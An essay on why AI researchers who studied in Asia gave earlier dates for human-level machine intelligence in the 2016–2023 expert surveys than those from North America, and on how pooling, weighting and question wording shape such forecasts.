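Comparisons between countries can mislead. At two Chinese universities, 80% of students thought that AI would do more good than harm, while 17% of American adults were optimistic about it. American experts, at 56%, were closer to the Chinese students than to the American public. Education, familiarity with AI and the wording of the question could each account for much of the gap between the students and the American public.

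Public polls group people by where they live, so a poll of households in Seoul or Delhi would measure opinion in a society that many researchers in the Asian group left years ago.

### Six explanations for the gap in dates

The simplest explanation is that researchers who studied in Asia believe AI is progressing faster. However, the Asian and North American groups nearly agreed about truck drivers in 2016, and the 2019 respondents' dates for specific milestones did not predict their dates for human-level machines. The groups may therefore agree about the next decade and disagree about how much remains after it. The 2023 survey could help settle this, because Grace and colleagues also asked respondents whether their own area of AI had moved faster in the first or second half of their time in it. Overall, 60% said the second half and 17% the first. If respondents from both regions described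 past progress in the same way and gave the same dates for near-term tasks, different beliefs about the pace of AI would be a poor explanation.

Research culture could also affect forecasts, perhaps because laboratories in Asia reward bold predictions while North American academics fear looking foolish. There is little direct evidence for this, and the 2019 survey gives a reason for doubt. Of its respondents, 39% had taken their first degree in Asia, but only 12% worked there and 9% had done or were doing a PhD there. Even if everyone who worked in Asia had also taken their first degree there, more than two-thirds of those with Asian first degrees worked elsewhere. Most had learned to do research outside Asia, so any cultural influence would have to come from their earlier education, their upbringing, or ties they kept up after leaving. If the culture of a person's current workplace explains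 much of the regional difference, researchers who left Asia long ago should give dates closer to those of their new colleagues than researchers who left recently.

The gap may instead come from who publishes at the sampled conferences. People working in Asia made up 12% of both respondents and non-respondents to the 2019 survey, so they were not unusually reluctant to respond. Few authors at those two conferences worked in Asia. Many Asian researchers had moved abroad, and they may have been more confident about the technology than classmates who chose another field or stayed at home. When Grace and colleagues added four more venues in 2023, the HLMI forecast hardly changed, which is slight evidence against this explanation. But they did not publish that comparison by region, and all six venues are international. Surveying researchers who publish mainly in Chinese, Japanese or Korean would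 be a better test. If they gave dates as early as the Asian group in these surveys, the choice of conferences would not be the cause.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This would create a regional gap only if it happened more in one region than in another, but the regions' response rates could still be the same. Suppose half the researchers from each region expect HLMI early and half expect it late. Among North Americans, 15% of each group respond. Among people who studied in Asia, 20% of those who expect HLMI early respond, as do 10% of those who expect it late. The overall response rate is 15% in both regions, yet two-thirds of the Asian respondents expect HLMI early.

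Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience gave an average probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, about three times the researchers' average. The wording, answer format and date also differed, but people who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical. Survey invitations are less selective, but in 2023 the payment service in some countries allowed only a donation to charity, so people there may have needed more interest in the subject to take part. Researchers could check for this by comparing people who answered the first invitation with those who answered only after several reminders, since reluctant respondents are probably more like non-respondents. If the regional gap were just as wide among reluctant respondents,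 it would be hard to attribute to self-selection.

People from different places may also read an English question differently. The size of the gap varies with the question, and a phrase such as "every task" is more open to interpretation than driving a truck. But two results from 2016 make a language barrier unlikely. First, most European researchers aren't native English speakers either, and they gave later dates than the Asian group. Second, the forecast for people who had studied in China was close to that of the Asian group as a whole. The rest of the group must therefore have given similar dates, not dates like those of Americans, even though most of them had studied in India, where many universities teach in English.

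Another possible explanation is that researchers who studied in Asia tend to give somewhat higher probabilities to whatever event a question names. They would then seem to expect HLMI sooner, and they would give extinction a higher probability when asked about it alone. On the five-outcome question, where the answers must add up to 100%, they couldn't raise every number at once, so the difference on the worst outcome could disappear. This would explain the puzzling 2023 results, but it is speculation. Comparing the two forms of the HLMI question could test it. The fixed-probabilities form asks for years, so a habit of giving high probabilities should have little effect on the answers. A regional gap of the same size on both forms would count against this explanation.

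Finally, the meaning of the gap depends on how survey teams group people. If where people earned their first degree had no connection with their expectations, grouping them by it would produce similar dates for each group. But a first degree from Asia may go along with other things that shape a forecast, such as a person's research area. Age seems an unlikely explanation, since Zhang and colleagues found that the number of years since a person's first degree did not predict their dates.

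Sorting the same respondents by workplace would help to separate these influences. If the gap disappeared, current surroundings would be a poor explanation, and early education or the decision to emigrate would become more likely. If it grew, the country of first degree would probably be a proxy for where people work now. The 2019 sample is too small for this, because 12% of the 289 people whose forecast dates Zhang and colleagues analysed is only about 35. The 2023 sample is large enough to be worth trying, if someone can establish where its respondents worked.

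## What is lost when experts from many countries are pooled

The respondents to the 2016 survey came from 43 countries, according to Grace and colleagues, but the headline forecast combines all their answers into one date, 2061. Pooling is useful because individual errors partly cancel out, so the average of many forecasts is often closer to the truth than one forecast picked at random, and because a planner may need a single number. However, the date depends on how the survey team combines the answers and how much weight each group gets, and it doesn't show how far apart the groups' forecasts are.

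### Two groups, one curve

Suppose a survey covers two groups of researchers. The early group gives HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years and the late group within 74 years, like the Asian and North American groups in 2016. The team can combine them by averaging their probabilities for each year:

F(t) = w F₁(t) + (1 − w) F₂(t).

Here F₁(t) is the early group's probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years, F₂(t) is the late group's, and *w* is the early group's share of the weight. To keep the arithmetic simple, give each group an invented curve of the form

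F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m),

where *m* is the group's median. For the early group, the chance that HLMI has still not arrived halves every 30 years, and for the late group every 74 years.

The pooled median depends heavily on *w*:

| Early group's share of the weight | Pooled median |
|---|---|
| 20% | 61 years |
| 50% | 46 years |
| 80% | 35 years |

The real surveys fit gamma curves, which can rise more slowly at first, but this makes little difference here. Gamma curves with a shape of 2 and the same two medians give 62, 46 and 35 years.

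At equal weights, averaging the two groups' curves gives a different date from averaging their medians. The medians, 30 and 74 years, have an arithmetic mean of 52 and a geometric mean of 47. The pooled curve passes 50% before year 52 because by then the early group is at 70% and the late group at 39%, which average more than 50%. All three dates are legitimate summaries, so a team has to say which one it used.

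In year 46, when the pooled curve reaches 50%, the early group's probability is 65% and the late group's is 35%. Neither group gives even odds for that year. The whole pooled curve has the same problem:

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 5 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| Late group | 11 years | 74 years | 246 years |
| Pooled, equal weights | 7 years | 46 years | 180 years |

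The bottom row would be the same if every respondent had answered 7, 46 and 180. When groups disagree, a policymaker can ask what each knows or assumes that the other doesn't, but there is no such disagreement to investigate when everyone is equally unsure.

For some purposes this loss doesn't matter. The early group gives HLMI a 37% chance of arriving within 20 years and the late group gives it 17%, so the pooled probability is 27%. Someone who trusts both groups equally and is only deciding whether a precaution is worth its expected cost can use the 27%. But someone deciding whether to fund more research into when HLMI will arrive needs to know that the groups disagree, because finding out which is right could change the plan.

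Pooling also makes surveys from different years harder to compare. If the early group's share of respondents rose from 20% to 50% between two surveys, the pooled date would move 15 years closer even if nobody had changed their mind. The actual mix changed far less between 2016 and 2023.

### Averaging curves or taking a middle curve

Zhang and colleagues replaced the average of the individual curves with one curve that has the median shape and median scale. Doing this with the 2016 survey moves the date for a 50% chance by three years, from 2061 to 2058, and the date for a 10% chance by seven years, from 2025 to 2032. The choice of method therefore matters most to anyone preparing for an early arrival.

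Zhang and colleagues had planned to average the curves but used the median method instead, citing evidence that it gives more accurate forecasts and noting that it is simpler to compute. When they ran the original method as a check, the year for a 50% chance in the 2019 data hardly changed. The evidence on accuracy can't come from forecasts of HLMI, though, since nobody can score those yet.

A median can also hide a change of opinion in one region. In a survey of 100 people whose curves all have the same shape, the 30 who studied in Asia might give the earliest dates. If those 30 all moved their median from 30 years to 10, the average curve would move noticeably, but the median scale would stay the same because the same people would still be in the middle of the ranking.

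Taking the median shape and the median scale separately can also produce a curve that matches no respondent's view. Suppose three respondents' curves have shapes of 1, 2 and 4 and scales of 10, 60 and 20 years. Their curves reach a 50% chance after 7, 101 and 73 years, so the median is 73 years. A curve with the median shape of 2 and the median scale of 20 reaches 50% after 34 years, less than half as long. The small difference between 2058 and 2061 suggests that this was not a serious problem with hundreds of respondents, but it could be for a small regional group.

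### No weight is neutral

Counting every respondent once looks neutral, but it gives most influence to the regions that supply the most respondents. The next table keeps the two invented curves and changes only the rule for weighting them:

| Rule | Early group : late group | Early group's weight | Pooled median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's weights for experts living in Asia and North America | 14 : 60 | 19% | 62 years |
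| One vote per respondent, as in 2016 | 68 : 64 | 52% | 45 years |
| One vote per respondent, as in 2023 | 624 : 414 | 60% | 42 years |
| One vote per country, for China, India and the United States | 2 : 1 | 67% | 39 years |
| One vote per inhabitant of Asia and North America | about 8 : 1 | 89% | 33 years |

The pooled median ranges from 33 to 62 years, although neither group's views change from row to row. The smaller regional gap of 2023 would narrow the range, but the choice of weights would still affect the date.

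The right way to weight responses depends on what the forecast is for. To describe opinion in the field, a team should weight each region by its number of researchers, not its number of respondents. In the 2019 survey, people who had studied in Asia made up 39% of respondents and 43% of a sample of non-respondents. Correcting for this would move the pooled median in the invented example by only about a year. The choice of whom to count as a researcher matters far more. Someone who publishes only in Chinese, or who works at a company that has stopped publishing, is not on the mailing list and so gets no weight.

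Weighting forecasts by country or population is hard to justify when the question is about a date. The number of people who live in India has no bearing on when machines will be able to do every task, and a survey of conference authors doesn't represent India's population anyway. Weighting makes sense for questions such as how much risk from AI people are willing to accept, because everyone who bears the risk has a claim to be heard.

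If the aim is accuracy, each group's weight in the pooled forecast should depend on how much the group knows and how independent its errors are from those of other groups. Nobody has measured either for forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

### Who dropped out of the 2019 follow-up

The mix of regions can also change when people stop responding. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted 352 people from the 2016 survey again, and 84 (24%) replied. Of those who replied, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The shares for North America were 30% and 20%. These figures imply that people who had studied in North America were about two and a half times as likely to reply as those who had studied in Asia.

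Zhang and colleagues then ran a multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. They report that no characteristic was significantly associated with replying. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the regression includes both "United States" and "North America", and both "China" and "Asia". Dividing one regional difference between overlapping labels makes the estimate for each label less certain.

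When the overlapping estimates are added together, people who had studied in the United States were about 20 percentage points more likely to reply than people who had studied in Asia outside China, and about 18 points more likely than people who had studied in China. Those differences are large, given that only 24% replied overall. A joint test of all the characteristics was also significant, so the people who replied did differ from those who didn't, although the regression can't attribute the difference to any one characteristic.

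The loss of these people may have affected the forecast. In 2016, the 49 people whose answers the team could match across the two surveys gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2062. The corresponding dates for the full 2016 sample, under the same method, were 2032 and 2058. We would expect later dates if many of the people who had studied in Asia dropped out, but with only 49 people, chance could also explain a difference of four or five years.

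The forecast moved from 2062 to 2076 among the same 49 people, so dropouts did not cause the shift. But it is mainly evidence about people who had studied outside Asia. If those who had studied in Asia came to expect earlier dates over the same three years, this follow-up would probably have missed it.

### When a thousand answers count as ten

Averaging removes errors only to the extent that people make them independently. If σ² is the variance of one person's error, *n* is the number of people, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors, then

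variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If the errors of the 1,714 people behind the 2023 HLMI forecast were uncorrelated, pooling their answers would reduce the variance by a factor of 1,714. A correlation of only 0.1 would lower that factor to about ten, the same as for ten independent people, and doubling the sample would then bring almost no improvement. The confidence bands on the published curves don't reflect this correlation because the teams calculate them by repeatedly resampling the respondents, so a band can be narrow even if everyone is wrong in the same direction.

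Respondents could share errors because they all answer the same questions, and in 2023 the form of the question alone halved or doubled the forecast number of years. Many also know the earlier results. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their past surveys attracted substantial public attention and that many researchers have taken one before. Someone who remembers reading "2060" may start from that year and adjust a little.

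Experts may also share older ideas. Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and whether it will be good, often share assumptions about how technology develops. They trace these assumptions to writers such as the computer scientist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated from the exponential improvement of computer hardware. Kurzweil predicted that the "Singularity", which he describes as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence, would come in the mid-2040s. If respondents in Beijing and Boston have both absorbed these assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Fisher and Severini's evidence comes from the history of ideas, so it doesn't show how many survey respondents think this way.

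A regional gap in forecasts suggests that the groups don't share every influence, which affects how much weight a small region deserves. Suppose 1,500 respondents come from one region and 200 from another, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each region and zero across regions. The large group provides as much information as about 9.9 independent people, and the small one as much as about 9.6. If both groups are equally good at forecasting, the most accurate average gives them almost equal weight, while counting every respondent equally gives the small group only 12% of the weight.

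### The same words and numbers can mean different things

If groups of experts were predicting when different events would happen, no weighting of their answers can correct the pooled forecast. This can easily happen in translation. For example, one Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median forecast gave a 50% chance of narrow systems that can do 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and 99% of tasks within 50 years. If a loose translation led half of an international sample to answer about the 90% threshold and the other half about the 99% threshold, the pooled median would be about 35 years with curves like those above, and it would not be a forecast of either event.

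Even a questionnaire in one language can be easier to interpret in some countries than in others. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues defined economically relevant tasks as those listed in O*NET, an American database of occupations. Several of their survey's milestones are also American, including a *New York Times* bestseller, a US Top 40 song and the Putnam mathematics competition. The HLMI definition requires machines to work "more cheaply than human workers" but doesn't specify where those workers live. A machine might cost less than a warehouse worker in Ohio but more than one in Bihar. If respondents thought of wages in the country where they grew up, those from lower-wage countries should have given later dates. That would have narrowed the gap between Asia and North America, so wage differences are a poor explanation for it.

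People also use probability scales differently. An answer of 50% can mean a carefully judged even chance or "I don't know". Small differences in how people use the scale can greatly shift a forecast date. Suppose two researchers hold the same belief about HLMI, but one writes down a 20% chance within 20 years and the other 30%. With the simple kind of curve used above, their median forecasts would be 62 and 39 years, respectively.

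In an extreme case cited by Grace and colleagues, a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and may be less easily swayed, but the example shows that a stated probability depends partly on what the respondent compares it with.

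### Keeping the regions apart

The simplest remedy is to publish a forecast for each region alongside the pooled one, with the number of respondents in each region. Readers can then weight the regions to suit their purpose.

The 2023 survey was large enough to separate forecasts by region. If answers varied as much as in 2016, the margin of error for the typical date would be about 10% for the 624 people who had studied in Asia, about 12% for the 414 who had studied in North America, and about 30% for the 72 from "other regions". That last group is also hard to interpret, because in 2016 the same label covered the Middle East, South America, Africa and Oceania.

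When regional forecasts are published, their labels may also mislead people, as "Asian respondents" did in 2016. The label referred to people who took their first degree in Asia, and saying so would have been clumsier but accurate.

Delphi surveys are an older model for such comparisons. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. In the early 1990s, experts in Japan and Germany answered the same Delphi questions about future technologies, and Cuhls and Kuwahara compared the two countries' answers.

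Asking about many technologies helps to distinguish a general habit of naming earlier or later dates from a disagreement about a particular technology. If experts in one country differ only in that habit, their dates should be earlier or later by a similar factor on every question.

The 2016 AI survey offers a small test of whether one group shortens every date by the same proportion. The North American group's date was 1.04 times as far away as the Asian group's for truck drivers, 1.3 times for surgeons, 2.0 times for retail salespeople and 2.5 times for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). These ratios are noisy because only some respondents saw each question, but they suggest that the proportion varies.

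A conventional Delphi with everyone on one panel would be a poor way to study regional disagreement, because the feedback encourages people to converge. A Policy Delphi is designed to bring out disagreements. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used one to question 29 European experts on AI governance over two rounds in 2024. They asked separately how probable and how desirable developments were, which makes it harder to mistake a hope for a forecast. The experts considered some of the most desirable policies, such as greater citizen participation, less likely to happen.

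The experts could also explain each answer in writing, and their comments helped the team spot badly phrased questions. Such comments would be useful in an international survey, where a strange answer may come from a misreading. In the first round, 36% of the 22 experts (about eight people) expected AI to have a transformative impact on society within two decades, and 18% (about four) expected extreme risks. With so few respondents, the study is more useful for its method than as an estimate of European opinion.

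Sarma and colleagues likewise value structured disagreement above consensus, arguing that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theoretical models or values. Separate regional curves can't identify the source of a disagreement on their own, but they show where to start looking for it.

### Reweighting the answers

Reweighting corrects a sample whose mix of groups differs from that of the population it should represent. Researchers divide each group's share of the population by its share of the sample and weight the group's answers by the result.

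In the 2019 follow-up, people who had studied in Asia made up about 18% of respondents whose region was known, but about 33% of everyone contacted whose region was known. Weighting the responses to match the people contacted would count each of their answers about 1.9 times and everyone else's about 0.8 times. With the invented curves, this would lower the pooled median from 62 years to about 54.

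Like LEAP's weights, this reweighting can't correct for differences within a group. Only about twelve people who had studied in Asia replied, so if they were unusually cautious or bold, reweighting would magnify the error. It also can't determine which population the sample should represent, so a team should choose and publish that population before seeing the results.

### Asking everyone to rate the same cases

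Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary cases that every respondent rates. They show whether groups apply a term or a scale in the same way.

A survey could test whether respondents interpret high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) the same way. It could describe machines that do all office work better and more cheaply than people but can't repair a boiler, and ask whether HLMI has arrived. Under the published definition, the answer is no. If 40% of one group and 10% of another said yes, part of any gap between their forecast dates would come from interpreting the definition differently.

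Vignettes can also test how people use probabilities. A survey might describe the evidence for a new medical treatment and ask how likely the treatment is to work. If one group consistently gave higher numbers for the same evidence, the team could adjust that group's forecasts for HLMI. This assumes that people use the scale for imaginary cases as they do for their own forecasts, and that all groups understand the cases the same way.

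The vignettes shouldn't be about the pace of AI progress. If the groups really disagree about how fast technology advances, they will rate such vignettes differently for that reason, and the adjustment would remove the disagreement the survey is meant to measure. With that precaution, vignettes seem well worth a few minutes of respondents' time. They would be most useful for surveys in several languages.

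### Giving more weight to better forecasters

Weighting experts' forecasts by past accuracy is attractive because the weights would be based on results rather than on an argument about fairness. Zhang and colleagues plan to score researchers' forecasts as more milestones are reached, and to check whether researchers' accuracy is related to when they expect human-level machines. But few forecasts have resolved so far, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses.

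The few forecasts that can be checked were not consistently too early or too late. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would beat top human poker players by the middle of 2021, and it did so in 2019. They gave the same chance that AI would beat the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds* by about the middle of 2020, but AI had not done so when Zhang and colleagues published their paper in 2022.

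Nobody knows whether other milestones have been met. The 2016 survey asked when a task would be feasible, which outsiders can't always observe. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues thought AI might already meet several of the language milestones, but they knew of nobody who had tested recent models against them. Their own survey asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to score.

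Scoring individuals would be unreliable because each respondent forecast only three milestones in 2019 and four in 2023. Scoring whole regions is more promising, since the 2023 survey collected about 250 forecasts for each of 39 tasks. But 39 events is a small sample, and one unexpected advance could settle several of them at once. A good record on these tasks might also be weak evidence of accuracy about HLMI, since the two kinds of forecast showed no clear relationship in 2019.

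The passage of time provides a test of its own, but a slow one. Each year without HLMI counts slightly more against the early group than against the late one. If each group starts with half the weight, then after *t* years without HLMI the early group's share should be

w′ = [1 − F₁(t)] / ([1 − F₁(t)] + [1 − F₂(t)]).

With the invented curves, ten years without HLMI would lower the early group's share from 50% to 47%, far too small a change to show which group forecasts better.
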